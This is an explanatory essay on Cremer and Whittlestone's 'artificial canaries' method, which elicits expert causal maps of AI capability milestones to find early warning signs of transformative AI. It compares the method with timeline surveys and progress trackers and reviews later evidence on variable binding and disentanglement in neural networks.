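# Artificial canaries: Cremer and Whittlestone's method for finding early warning signs of AI progress

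## What problem were artificial canaries meant to solve?

An artificial canary is a milestone in AI research whose achievement warns that some larger event, with lasting effects on society, has become nearer or more likely. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried underground, because bad air would overcome the bird before it overcame the miners. Carla Zoe Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Jess Whittlestone, also of the Cambridge centre, proposed a method for finding such milestones in 2020 and developed it further in 2021. They proposed asking experts which capabilities AI still lacks and how those capabilities depend on one another, having the experts draw these dependencies, and then watching for the few capabilities that many others depend on. If AI gained one of those, people would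 know to monitor more closely and open a public debate before the larger event happened.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) use "transformative AI" to mean a range of possible advances that could affect society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. Their examples run from machine learning systems that manage safety-critical infrastructure to language models that corrupt the information people find online. Because the term is so broad, a canary only makes sense relative to one chosen event, as they had pointed out in their 2020 workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*. For example, a warning sign for the automation of half of all jobs may not warn of election manipulation. They gave most attention to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that performs like an average human adult on the key cognitive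 measures needed for economically relevant tasks.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Artificial canaries were meant to address a problem that Cremer and Whittlestone take from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can hardly foresee a technology's effects before it is in use, but once it is in use, it may be too late to change them, and some of the harm may already have happened. For example, language models might corrupt online information. A legislator who writes a rule before such models exist has to guess how people will use them, while one who waits for evidence faces companies and users who already depend on them.

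Cremer and Whittlestone propose anticipatory governance, which means preparing for and shaping a technology's effects before they occur. They want governments to concentrate on applications close enough to deployment that people can still meaningfully influence them, but whose effects nobody yet sees, rather than prepare for everything. A canary is supposed to show that an application has reached that stage.

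Nobody can observe the social effects of a technology that does not exist, but researchers can observe whether its technical prerequisites exist. This does not remove the dilemma, and it helps only if experts can identify the prerequisites in advance and the event does not follow too soon after them. In support of the approach, Cremer and Whittlestone point to cases where one capability made many others possible. Some researchers think that a musical protolanguage made grammar possible in early humans. In AI, many-layered networks and stochastic gradient descent (a procedure that improves a network by small repeated corrections) arguably led to the unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Both cases were identified in hindsight, so they make it plausible that such enabling steps exist but do not show that experts would have recognised one beforehand.

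### Timeline surveys

By 2021 researchers had put much effort into forecasting AI, mostly through expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgement through interviews, surveys or workshops. These forecasts usually gave a date. In the best-known example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues reported a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They received 352 responses, a response rate of 21%. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching HLMI within 45 years, or by about 2061.

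Individual forecasts varied widely, and respondents from Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those from North America. The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. When the team asked about the automation of all human jobs, the 50% point was about 120 years away, later than for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job.

Some of Cremer and Whittlestone's objections concern the reliability of expert surveys. The questions are often ambiguous, the organisers define expertise narrowly, and the respondents get no training in making numerical forecasts. When the experts disagree, a reader can't tell which of them, if any, is the better forecaster.

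Their other complaint applies even to accurate forecasts. If the estimate of 45 years had been exactly right, an official who read it in 2016 would still not have known what to look out for in 2020, or what news should change the estimate. If one researcher expects HLMI in 2035 and another in 2100, the dates do not show whether they disagree about the limits of current methods, about money or about the meaning of the question. Some surveyors did ask about intermediate steps. In a 2011 study, Seth Baum and colleagues asked when AI would pass the Turing Test, pass third grade or do work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and Grace's team asked about many specific tasks. But a separate date for each step does not show how success at one should change expectations about the rest.

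Grace ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their combined forecast put the 50% point at 2047, fourteen years earlier than the forecast made seven years before. The two figures don't show which developments in AI caused the change.

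A different group expects HLMI far sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median answer was 2030 in a survey of forecasters about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that 90% of them expected HLMI by 2040. It describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose outlook is common among people who work on AI safety, so they don't represent the whole field. They predicted the year's benchmark scores about right but underestimated revenue growth. Predicting test scores well a year ahead is only weak evidence that their HLMI dates are right.

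These dates also don't all refer to the same thing. The 2025 forecasters took HLMI to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no condition about cost. Cremer and Whittlestone's standard, the average adult, is lower than both this definition and the earlier one. But a footnote in their 2020 paper describes AI with the cognitive ability to do every task better than human workers, which is a much higher standard than the definition it explains.

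The criticism applies only partly to the newest panels. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports wide disagreement among the experts and analyses their written reasons. In a later wave, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists also said what they thought would enable or block artificial general intelligence. These reasons partly explain why experts disagree, but they do not yet provide the ordering of milestones that Cremer and Whittlestone wanted, from which someone could choose the one to watch.

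### Progress trackers

Other researchers were measuring the current state of AI. Cremer and Whittlestone cite the *State of AI Report*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's record of AI progress, the website Papers with Code and Stanford's *AI Index*. These collections have roughly the opposite weakness to the surveys. They follow the present closely, but their compilers do not systematically try to identify which measures matter most for preparing for transformative AI. This matters because a government office with a handful of staff cannot follow every measure.

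The *AI Index* has become broader still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares private investment across the United States, China and Europe, and estimates that American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI by early 2026. It also reports that 59% of respondents worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, up from 55% the year before. Officials may want these numbers, but the report doesn't indicate whether a change in any of them should prompt preparations for, say, the automation of a whole occupation.

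It seems a little unfair to criticize the trackers for this, since they are meant to be broad. Nobody can rank indicators by importance without first deciding which event to worry about. Cremer and Whittlestone's method starts with that decision, so it allows a ranking that the compilers of a general index can't produce. Cremer and Whittlestone would also need much of the trackers' data to establish that a canary has arrived, so their proposal is better understood as a way to choose among measurements than as a rival to the trackers.

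### Etzioni's canaries and Gruetzemacher's maps

The political scientist Allan Dafoe used the image of canaries before Cremer and Whittlestone did, in a 2018 podcast interview. Their workshop paper cites a 2020 MIT Technology Review article by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as its inspiration. In that article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, Etzioni asked what would alert people that superintelligence was close. He ruled out the Turing Test because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He also ruled out victories at Go and poker, arguing that human engineers had done most of the work by framing the problem.

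He then offered four canaries of his own:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does who decides to learn to drive and works out what to practise;
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people;
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, beyond reading scans;
- a substantive conversation on a rich topic with an assistant such as Alexa, which at the time could not work out whether "it" in a sentence meant a trophy or a suitcase.

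Etzioni meant the list to reassure people. He argued that none of the canaries was close to collapsing, so fear of superintelligence distracted from present problems such as bias in criminal sentencing. Once one did collapse, he thought there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and draw red lines.

*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this step. The reply agrees that an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would be a sign of human-level AI, but argues that little time would remain by then. If preparation takes many years, waiting for such a sign is like refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic has begun. A commenter on the reply pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had already raised the best machine score on trophy-and-suitcase puzzles from 63% to 71%,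 compared with about 92% for people. Within three years of Etzioni's article, ChatGPT could hold the sort of conversation he had chosen as his fourth canary.

The reply shows that the list is flawed because its canaries come late. Driving and medicine each require many abilities at once, so AI would succeed at them only near the end of its development. Cremer and Whittlestone look for earlier warnings in capabilities that many later ones depend on. This approach should give more notice, though they concede that in some cases a canary could lead to very rapid progress on the later capabilities.

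To find such capabilities, Cremer and Whittlestone drew on the work of Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher in technology forecasting. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2019) considered forecasts that consist only of dates undesirable, and proposed a map in which each point is a technology and each arrow is a causal link. Forecasters would first use established techniques to estimate dates for the nearest technologies. Those techniques don't work for more distant technologies, so forecasters would instead run many random simulations through the links that experts had judged to hold, producing a spread of likely dates.

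One established technique is Delphi, in which organisers put questions to experts, who answer anonymously. The organisers then send round a summary of the answers and ask again. Cremer and Whittlestone describe the framework as one that emphasises Delphi, although Gruetzemacher treats it as an optional component alongside others such as prediction markets. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a version of Delphi to find out what forecasting researchers thought most urgent. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered the opening questions and 12 went on to rate the resulting topics. The experts rated how to make forecasts guide action among the highest priorities. The panel was small, but the result suggests that people in the field shared the complaint about bare dates.

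Gruetzemacher's map is still used to predict dates. Cremer and Whittlestone kept the map but dropped the dates, and used the arrows to decide which milestones deserve attention. In place of Etzioni's personal list, they offered a procedure that other people can repeat and dispute, and partly tried it out using interviews with 25 experts. They also proposed that a warning should prompt participatory technology assessment, an organised process in which citizens help to judge a technology. They believed they were the first to set out in detail how to identify and use artificial canaries, and the first to combine AI forecasting with this kind of public deliberation.

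Cremer and Whittlestone presented a workshop paper on forecasting, monitoring and research priorities in 2020, at a meeting on evaluating AI progress that was part of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They added the democratic argument, and a second worked example on the manipulation of voters, in the article that the *International Journal of Interactive Multimedia and Artificial Intelligence* published on 24 February 2021. Open Book Publishers republished the article in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024, *Artificial Canaries*).

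## How does the method choose a canary, and how far can its map be trusted?

The organisers of a study have to choose the event and the experts before anyone can list milestones, and these choices probably affect the result as much as any later step. Cremer and Whittlestone deliberately keep their instructions loose because each event is likely to need its own version of the method.

### From an event to a list of milestones

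The event can be a technology such as HLMI, an application such as flexible robotics, or an effect on society such as the automation of at least half of all jobs. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the method doesn't help in choosing between them, and suggest that the citizens a technology would affect could help identify the initial concerns. They also expect a map to be less reliable the more abstract its event is, so HLMI is a hard case by their account.

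For HLMI, Cremer and Whittlestone would invite machine learning researchers, computer scientists, cognitive scientists, philosophers, developmental psychologists, evolutionary biologists and specialists in animal cognition. The computer scientists know what present systems can do, while the others know something about the order in which abilities develop in children and animals. It is unclear how well that order applies to machines. Children learn to hold a conversation before they get good at chess, but computers beat the best human chess players more than two decades before they could converse decently.

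The organisers ask a machine learning researcher about the limits of the methods he or she uses every day, and a psychologist which human capacities machines still lack. They do not ask anyone to describe the path to HLMI, because nobody has followed it and experts would have to go beyond what they know. The organisers then restate each limit as an ability. If a researcher complains that neural networks need enormous amounts of data, the milestone is the ability to learn from small amounts.

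This makes the question much easier to answer, but an expert can be right that current methods have a certain limit and wrong that AI must overcome it to reach the event, since developers may find a way around it. Interviews also reveal only the obstacles that someone has noticed. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest following the interviews with a survey of a much larger group, to see which milestones are widely accepted as important. Such a survey can remove a milestone that only one expert thinks is important, but it won't add missing ones if respondents only rate a list.

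### Drawing and merging the graph

In a workshop, the experts get brief training and then draw a causal graph in which each node is a milestone. An arrow from A to B means at minimum that progress on A will allow further progress on B. Experts can give an arrow a stronger meaning if the study calls for it, for instance that A is necessary for B. Under either meaning, achieving A does not bring about B by itself.

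To reach a shared graph, experts can each draw one alone and then agree on a common version in a mediated discussion, or the whole group can debate until it agrees on a single graph. In their 2020 version, Cremer and Whittlestone had small groups of mixed expertise each draw a graph. The organisers would start the final graph from whatever all the groups had in common, put the remaining disagreements to a mediated discussion and hold a vote on anything still in dispute. A vote doesn't end the disagreement, and on the final graph an arrow that won by eight votes to seven looks the same as one that everybody drew. Cremer and Whittlestone later suggested marking uncertain parts of the graph, which would help show the difference.

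In 2020, they also recommended a kind of graph called a fuzzy cognitive map. *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map*, a study of the bio-based economy in England's Humber region, traces the technique to Bart Kosko, who extended the political scientist Robert Axelrod's cognitive maps. Each node has a value from 0 to 1 that shows how far a milestone is present, and each arrow can have a weight that shows how strongly one milestone influences another. In the usual calculation, if A has a value of 0.5 and the arrow from A to B has a weight of 0.8, A contributes 0.4 to B. A computer adds up all the contributions to B, converts the total into a new value between 0 and 1, and repeats this across the map to simulate how a change spreads.

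The Humber study cautions that these values are only relative. A milestone at 0.6 is further along than one at 0.3, but 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance or 60% of the work. In 2021 Cremer and Whittlestone no longer recommended fuzzy maps in particular and left the choice of graph open. They thought numbers could give a false sense of certainty about very broad questions but might help in narrower fields with more evidence.

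### Potent nodes and bottlenecks

The 2020 version chose canaries by counting the arrows leading out of each milestone. A milestone with significantly more outgoing arrows than the others is a potent node, because progress on it should help with many other milestones. The experts decide how many arrows count as significant. The 2021 version kept this rule and added bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a milestone that AI must achieve before it can reach some important later one, because the graph shows no other route to it.

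An invented example shows how differently the two rules work. Suppose that experts have agreed on six milestones, O, P, Q, R, S and T, which lead to an event X by eight arrows:

- P to Q, P to R and P to S;
- O to S;
- Q to T, R to T and S to T;
- T to X.

| Milestone | Outgoing arrows | Does every route to X pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| O | 1 | No |
| P | 3 | No |
| Q | 1 | No |
| R | 1 | No |
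| S | 1 | No |
| T | 1 | Yes |

P is the potent node. If AI gains P, three other milestones come within reach, and AI must still gain at least one of them and then T before X can happen, so P gives early warning. But AI could also reach X through O, S and T without ever gaining P, and people who watched only P would then have no warning. The 2020 rule would not select T, because T has only one outgoing arrow. Every route to X goes through T, though, so someone who watches T is sure to get a warning if the graph is complete, but only one step before X.

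The count can also change easily when the graph is revised. If new research showed that O helps with Q and R as well as with S, O would have three outgoing arrows and be as potent as P. If the experts also decided that P is really two milestones, one leading to Q and R and the other to S, the halves would have two arrows and one. O would then be the only canary, although nothing about AI had changed. Splitting a later milestone can instead raise the count of an earlier one. If the experts had split S in the original graph, with arrows from both O and P to each half, P would have had four arrows.

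Cremer and Whittlestone foresee some of this. They expect that poorly understood milestones will turn out to be several smaller ones, and that newly discovered connections will turn other nodes into canaries. But they give no rule for how finely to divide milestones, so the ranking depends partly on the terms the experts choose. T keeps its position through all the changes above, but would lose it if the map were missing an arrow from S directly to X.

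The answers in the table also depend on what the arrows mean. T can block X only if the arrow between them means "is necessary for". On the minimum meaning, progress on T allows further progress on X, but AI might still reach X some other way. If every arrow means "is necessary for", however, S needs both O and P, and T needs Q, R and S. AI then has to gain all six milestones, so P is no longer avoidable and every milestone is a bottleneck. To get the answers in the table, the experts would have to record three things that plain arrows don't show: O or P alone is enough for S, any one of Q, R and S is enough for T, and X cannot happen without T.

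A Bayesian network is a causal graph that shows how the causes of each node combine. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of the nodes that point to it. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online system that helps groups without special training build such a network. Building one requires many more judgements from the experts. T has three arrows coming in, so they would have to estimate eight probabilities for T alone, about a capability that does not exist yet. For an event like HLMI, labelling each arrow "needed" or "one way among several" would probably provide most of the benefit with much less work.

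### Whose judgement goes into the arrows?

Cremer and Whittlestone warn that machine learning researchers may overrate the importance of their own areas, and that people from other fields often don't fully understand what current systems can and cannot do. They recommend a mixed panel of both groups, whose errors should partly cancel out.

The best evidence for this remedy comes from fisheries. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues averaged the causal maps of people who use a fishery (*Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, 2020). They found that the pooled map of a diverse crowd was comparable to the best scientific understanding and better than the maps of more uniform groups. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues then generated many virtual groups at random and compared their maps with a model that scientists use for fishery management (*The diversity bonus in pooling local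 knowledge*, 2021). They again found that diversity helped.

In both studies, the result depends on how the pooling is done. In the 2020 study, a larger sample could produce a worse map than a smaller one. The effect reversed when the researchers first averaged within each type of stakeholder and then across the types, which stops the most numerous type from dominating. A majority vote on a canary map has no such protection, so on a panel of twelve machine learning researchers and three psychologists, the machine learning researchers could settle every disputed arrow by themselves. Letting each discipline agree on its own graph before merging them would be an easy improvement. Also, people who fish can see how a fishery responds to what they do, whereas no expert has watched AI approach HLMI.

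Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a diverse panel is harder to bring to agreement and that a smaller, less diverse group is tempting. Gerrits et al. (2017) tested two shortcuts in group modelling in an experiment with a public organisation. They used a homogeneous group and started from a model made by the client instead of by experts. The shortcuts worsened most of the outcomes measured, and Gerrits et al. advise against both.

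Even a fairly uniform group may fail to agree on a map. *Ecosystems in the Mind*, a study of how people understand a Turkish wetland, describes a 1975 exercise in which eight students could not reach a consensus and had to vote on the links. The study also warns that powerful members can distort a group's map, so it combined individual maps mathematically. Opposite signs for the same link cancelled out, while matching signs made the link stronger. Nicholson and colleagues address the same problem by keeping contributions anonymous and having each person finish a first attempt before seeing anyone else's. Cremer and Whittlestone allow either individual graphs followed by discussion or a single graph drawn by the whole group. The first option therefore looks safer, but they preferred the second for their voter manipulation example because the discussion would bring out the reasons behind each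 connection.

### Would another group draw the same map?

If two equally good panels would choose different canaries, a government has little reason to act on either panel's choice. There is limited research on this. Nicholson and colleagues call the elicitation of causal structure "a relatively under-explored area", and Crawford, Bolger and colleagues (2020) complain in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process* that groups have lacked validated methods for building Bayesian networks together.

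The most relevant comparison comes from town planning. Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann (2022), in *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring*, had separate groups each map how to sustain and improve the buildings, water and green space of Thamesmead in London. They compared two groups of four in detail, one drawn from local government, a water company, an environmental charity and the Environment Agency, and the other entirely from a housing association. The two groups' maps had 246 and 220 connections. Only biodiversity was among the three nodes with the most connections on both maps. The mixed group's most connected node was the recreational use of nature, and the housing association's was its investment programme.

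This is discouraging for someone who wants to choose canaries by counting arrows, but it is not a clean test. The two groups had different jobs, so each may have been right about its own part of the problem. One group also met in person while the other met online. The researchers counted incoming and outgoing arrows together, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone would ignore the incoming ones, which put the investment programme first. In the invented example, counting both kinds would put T first with four arrows, ahead of P with three. The term "potent" also has more than one meaning. Following earlier work on cognitive maps, Pluchinotta and colleagues use it for something that influences several areas of a map, whereas three outgoing arrows could all lead to the same small area.

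Other studies are more encouraging. *Using Group Model Building to Describe the System Driving Unhealthy Eating* reports that participants grouped by island at a Caribbean workshop identified very similar major pathways and drivers, though they were mapping a familiar, present-day problem. In *The Use of Cognitive Mapping in Eliciting and Evaluating Group Cognitions*, Curşeu, Schalk and Schruijer (2010) followed 72 student groups through 14-week research projects. The groups' conceptual maps were stable over time and helped to explain how well the groups performed. This is some evidence that a group's map records a settled view rather than a passing one, although a settled view can still be mistaken.

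Disagreement about the strength of the arrows may matter less than disagreement about which arrows exist. *Beyond DAGs* (2019) used a fuzzy cognitive map to study the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. When the researchers replaced the map's finely graded weights with coarser ones, the share of starting scenarios that ended in peace fell only from about 20% to about 15%. But they did not test different nodes or arrows, which the canary rules depend on, and they accept that other analysts might choose different ones from the same material. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) proposes measuring an expert's relevance by how far the answers from that expert's map differ from those of the combined map. This could show organisers which experts change the outcome, but it would not settle which nodes and arrows are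 correct.

Published studies often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. *Diverse Approaches to Creating and Using Causal Loop Diagrams*, a review of public health research, found that researchers alone had drawn 10 of 23 diagrams, and that accounts of group sessions often didn't make clear what the groups had done. *Using Expert Elicitation and Systems Mapping to Support Social Innovation*, a study of a British fish finger made from local catch, lists poor reproducibility among the method's inherent weaknesses but notes that a structured procedure can reduce the problem.

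In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone themselves presented their map of AI milestones as one possibility among many, citing Baum's survey as a sign that experts find many different relationships between milestones plausible. *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making* reviews 25 health projects in nine countries, whose researchers used such maps to bring out and share people's views of how change could happen, not as predictive models. A canary, however, does require a modest prediction that progress on one milestone will make progress on certain others more likely.

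### False alarms and wrong maps

Cremer and Whittlestone respond to this uncertainty mainly by setting a low threshold for what counts as a canary. They argue that it is better to spend slightly too much on watching milestones that turn out not to matter than to miss a large effect on society. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that missing a genuine warning does harm M, that a false alarm does harm F, and that a candidate has a probability p of being genuine. Watching it is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p must be greater than F ÷ (M + F). If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, any candidate with more than about a 5% chance of being genuine is worth watching.

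The conclusion depends on how the two harms compare in size, and Cremer and Whittlestone estimate neither. "Slightly" is plausible if a canary only prompts an analyst to read more papers. It is less plausible if each canary is supposed to start a public debate, and officials who have responded to several false alarms may ignore the next alarm.

A low threshold also works less well on a graph than in the formula, because experts would be lowering a number of arrows instead of a probability. In the invented example, a threshold of two or three arrows selects only P. A threshold of one selects all six milestones, so the organisers would have to watch everything, which the method was meant to avoid. No threshold will catch a milestone that nobody put on the map.

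A wrong map could draw attention to an unimportant line of research, waste money and distract people from something more serious. Cremer and Whittlestone reply that the realistic alternative is worse, because either nobody prepares or officials rely on the ad hoc guesses of individual scholars, which "we should expect to be incorrect more often" than a structured group judgement. They mostly assert this. They cite general work on the advantages of diverse groups, and the fishery studies lend the claim some support, but nobody in that research compared a group's map of future technology with the guesses of individuals. Governments that all follow the same map will also share its mistakes, whereas governments that follow different advisers will probably make different mistakes, and one of them may notice what the others missed.

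Their better argument is that scientists already work from maps of this kind. A researcher who picks one project over another is betting on what it will make possible, and drawing the map lets others see and criticize that bet. This seems right, and it is a good reason to draw maps. It is a weaker reason to trust them many steps ahead, because a researcher usually bets on the next step or two and finds out fairly soon whether the bet was bad.

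Cremer and Whittlestone accept that only trials can show how accurate the method is, with someone tracking its predictions as AI advances. In other fields, people can check a causal graph sooner. Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, tested a hand-drawn graph of sleep and health against an existing dataset of 400 records. The data supported every arrow except those from physical activity to stress and from stress to heart rate. No such dataset exists for capabilities that AI has yet to gain, so testing an arrow between two of them has to wait until AI achieves at least one.

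## What warning signs did the authors name, and how have they held up?

The warning signs for HLMI come from 25 interviews that Cremer conducted in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. She asked each expert what stood between deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and HLMI, and adapted the questions to their field. One question was why nobody could yet automate writing the discussion section of a scientific paper.

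Eight of the experts specialised in machine learning and seven in other areas of computer science. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Cremer wanted a wide range of arguments rather than a representative sample, and she reported the sample's biases. By her account, 23 of the 25 were white men, and most worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley. She also preferred people who already knew the idea of HLMI. This preference probably matters most here, because researchers who think HLMI is a fanciful goal might have named different obstacles.

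### From 40 limitations to three canaries

Cremer kept the terms used by the 25 experts and ended up with 40 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone list 34 milestones based on these, from grammar and common sense to conscious perception, and accept that some may be the same ability under different names. They acknowledge that they drew the causal graph themselves, and write that the method's value lies in letting a group of experts deliberate. Their trial left out the workshop, the mediated discussion and the vote.

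The graph doesn't quite match the list. It includes catastrophic forgetting (a network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones) and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a network), which are problems rather than abilities, and it leaves out conscious perception and interpretability. It also combines representation, variable binding and disentanglement into one node, which is more likely to be identified as a canary because it has the arrows of all three milestones.

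Cremer and Whittlestone name three candidates:

- Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement. They expect this ability to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store and recognise knowledge and use it again in new situations.
- Positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that nobody can see in a scene, such as number or intention. On their map this ability depends on concept formation and leads to reasoning about causes.

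Variable binding means connecting a thing with its attributes, or a symbol with its value. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a red, a green and a blue square, where a system must track which colour belongs to which square. Disentanglement means separating an observation into its parts, so a system can recognise and recombine them elsewhere. For example, a system that has separated colour from shape can recognise a purple square after seeing only purple circles and red squares.

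In their 2020 version, Cremer and Whittlestone named only the first two canaries and called the first "symbol-like representations". They added the third within a year, using the same interviews, so a new panel might well change the list more.

### The arrows around flexible memory

Flexible memory is the only canary for which Cremer and Whittlestone explain the arrows one by one. They label them a to F:

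- Arrow a leads into flexible memory from the first canary. Raw observations contain too much detail to store efficiently, so a system needs compact, abstract representations first.
- Arrow B leads from flexible memory to reinterpretation. A system can revise old data in light of new information only if it can retrieve and alter what it stored.
- Arrows C and E, which share one explanation, concern learning from a changing stream of data and continual learning. For both, a system must store, retrieve and modify earlier data as new data comes in.
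- Arrow D leads to brittle environments, where rewards may come long after the actions that earned them. A system has to remember what it did and keep updating its best guess about what works.
- Arrow F leads to analogical reasoning, because comparing a new situation with an old one requires retrieving a representation of the old one.

Most of these explanations treat flexible memory as a requirement, which is stronger than the minimum meaning of an arrow. If arrow F means that flexible memory is required, an AI that learned to reason by analogy without one would prove the arrow wrong. Under the weaker meaning, almost any order of events would be compatible with the map, which would make it hard to test.

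### Have neural networks learned to bind variables?

Neural networks can learn variable binding, at least in simple cases. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 17-line programs. A program might set k to 2, j to k and w to j, among irrelevant lines, and ask for the value of w. The network started by guessing numbers and got about 12% right. It then learned to pick the number in the first or second line, raising its accuracy to 56%. Finally it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and got more than 99.9% right on programs it had not seen.

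Large models show something similar without special training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how the open model Llama3-70B works out an abstract rule from examples. Components in its early layers convert words into abstract variables, those in the middle layers find the pattern among the variables, and those in later layers retrieve the word for the predicted variable.

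In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) gave networks an example in the pattern ABA or ABB, made of arbitrary tokens, and had them complete a new example by the same rule. To test whether a network represented the roles A and B separately from the tokens, they swapped its internal representations of the two roles and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never switched in networks trained on 200 examples, and always switched in those trained on 100,000 or more. More varied training data made the mechanism more likely to appear, and even a much simpler kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, developed it.

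Cremer's experts disagreed about the limits of deep learning. The pessimists thought that grammar and disentangled representations required insights beyond deep learning, while the optimists thought that deep learning could achieve them or that intelligence didn't require them. The optimists look right so far about variable binding, since ordinary networks learned it from varied data, but those networks were small and the tasks were artificial.

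Li and Webb also show why an ordinary test score can't establish that this canary has arrived. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on two rules and networks trained on ten all solved the task, but exchanging the roles switched the answer in 5% of cases for the two-rule networks and 95% for the ten-rule networks. When each token always had the same role in training, networks could memorise the roles and still score almost perfectly on similar problems, but those with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

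Binding in larger models also has limits. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and the foods they love. Earlier research had suggested that models find the answer by its position in the list. In one model given a list of 20 pairs or groups, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The models made up for this with two other mechanisms, one that uses the word in the question to find its partner and one that points directly to the answer.

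### Disentanglement

The evidence on disentanglement is harder to interpret. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports that the model Qwen2.5-7B represents each of 26 program variables in its own tight cluster, whatever code surrounds it. This looks like a clean separation of a variable from its context, but some separation was to be expected because the analysis kept only the 30 dimensions that best predicted which variable was present.

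Other researchers look at single neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable and that the field had misread its famous counterexamples, such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

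inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and got a mixed result. The test measured how many of its neurons a model has to keep for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons. Someone who wants to know whether disentanglement improves with size could cite either number.

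None of this quite measures the milestone Cremer's experts described. They meant an ability to recognise the parts of an observation and recombine them in new contexts, and the tidiness of a network's neurons may not show whether it has that ability. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that networks can do well on benchmarks while their internal representations remain fractured and entangled. If that hypothesis is right, AI may reach later milestones without the clean representations that the map places before them.

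### Did the milestones fall in the expected order?

In an online discussion of the interviews, one reader objected that they came before GPT-3 and the image models CLIP and DALL-E, and called some of the quotations already obsolete. Cremer replied that no expert's position depended on a few papers, so one year of progress could not make the analysis irrelevant or clearly settle the debate. She added that both sides relied partly on views that nobody could yet falsify. A later commenter revisited the list of limitations and thought that most of them had been overcome by 2023, giving grammar as an example.

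Grammar is a good example, but "most" is an impression rather than a count. The list also includes conscious perception, which nobody knows how to test in a machine, and learning efficiently from small amounts of data, which another participant in the discussion thought deep learning still did badly. Cremer and Whittlestone didn't define what counts as meeting each milestone, so two people could count very different numbers of the 34 as met today.

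The map puts variable binding before grammar. ChatGPT was writing grammatical English in 2022, while the earliest studies of binding in transformers that Wu and colleagues discuss are from 2023. The map's order could still be right, because earlier models may have bound variables before anyone looked. But the timing counts against variable binding as a warning sign, because an official waiting for evidence of it would have seen fluent chatbots first. A behavioural test like Li and Webb's reversal of roles could have given earlier notice if people had designed one in 2020 and agreed on a passing score.

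The smaller experiments also show that partial success on a later milestone can come before the ability that the map treats as its foundation. Wu and colleagues' network reached 56% accuracy with shortcuts before it learned to bind variables properly. Some of Li and Webb's networks solved their task without symbols and developed them only after much more training.
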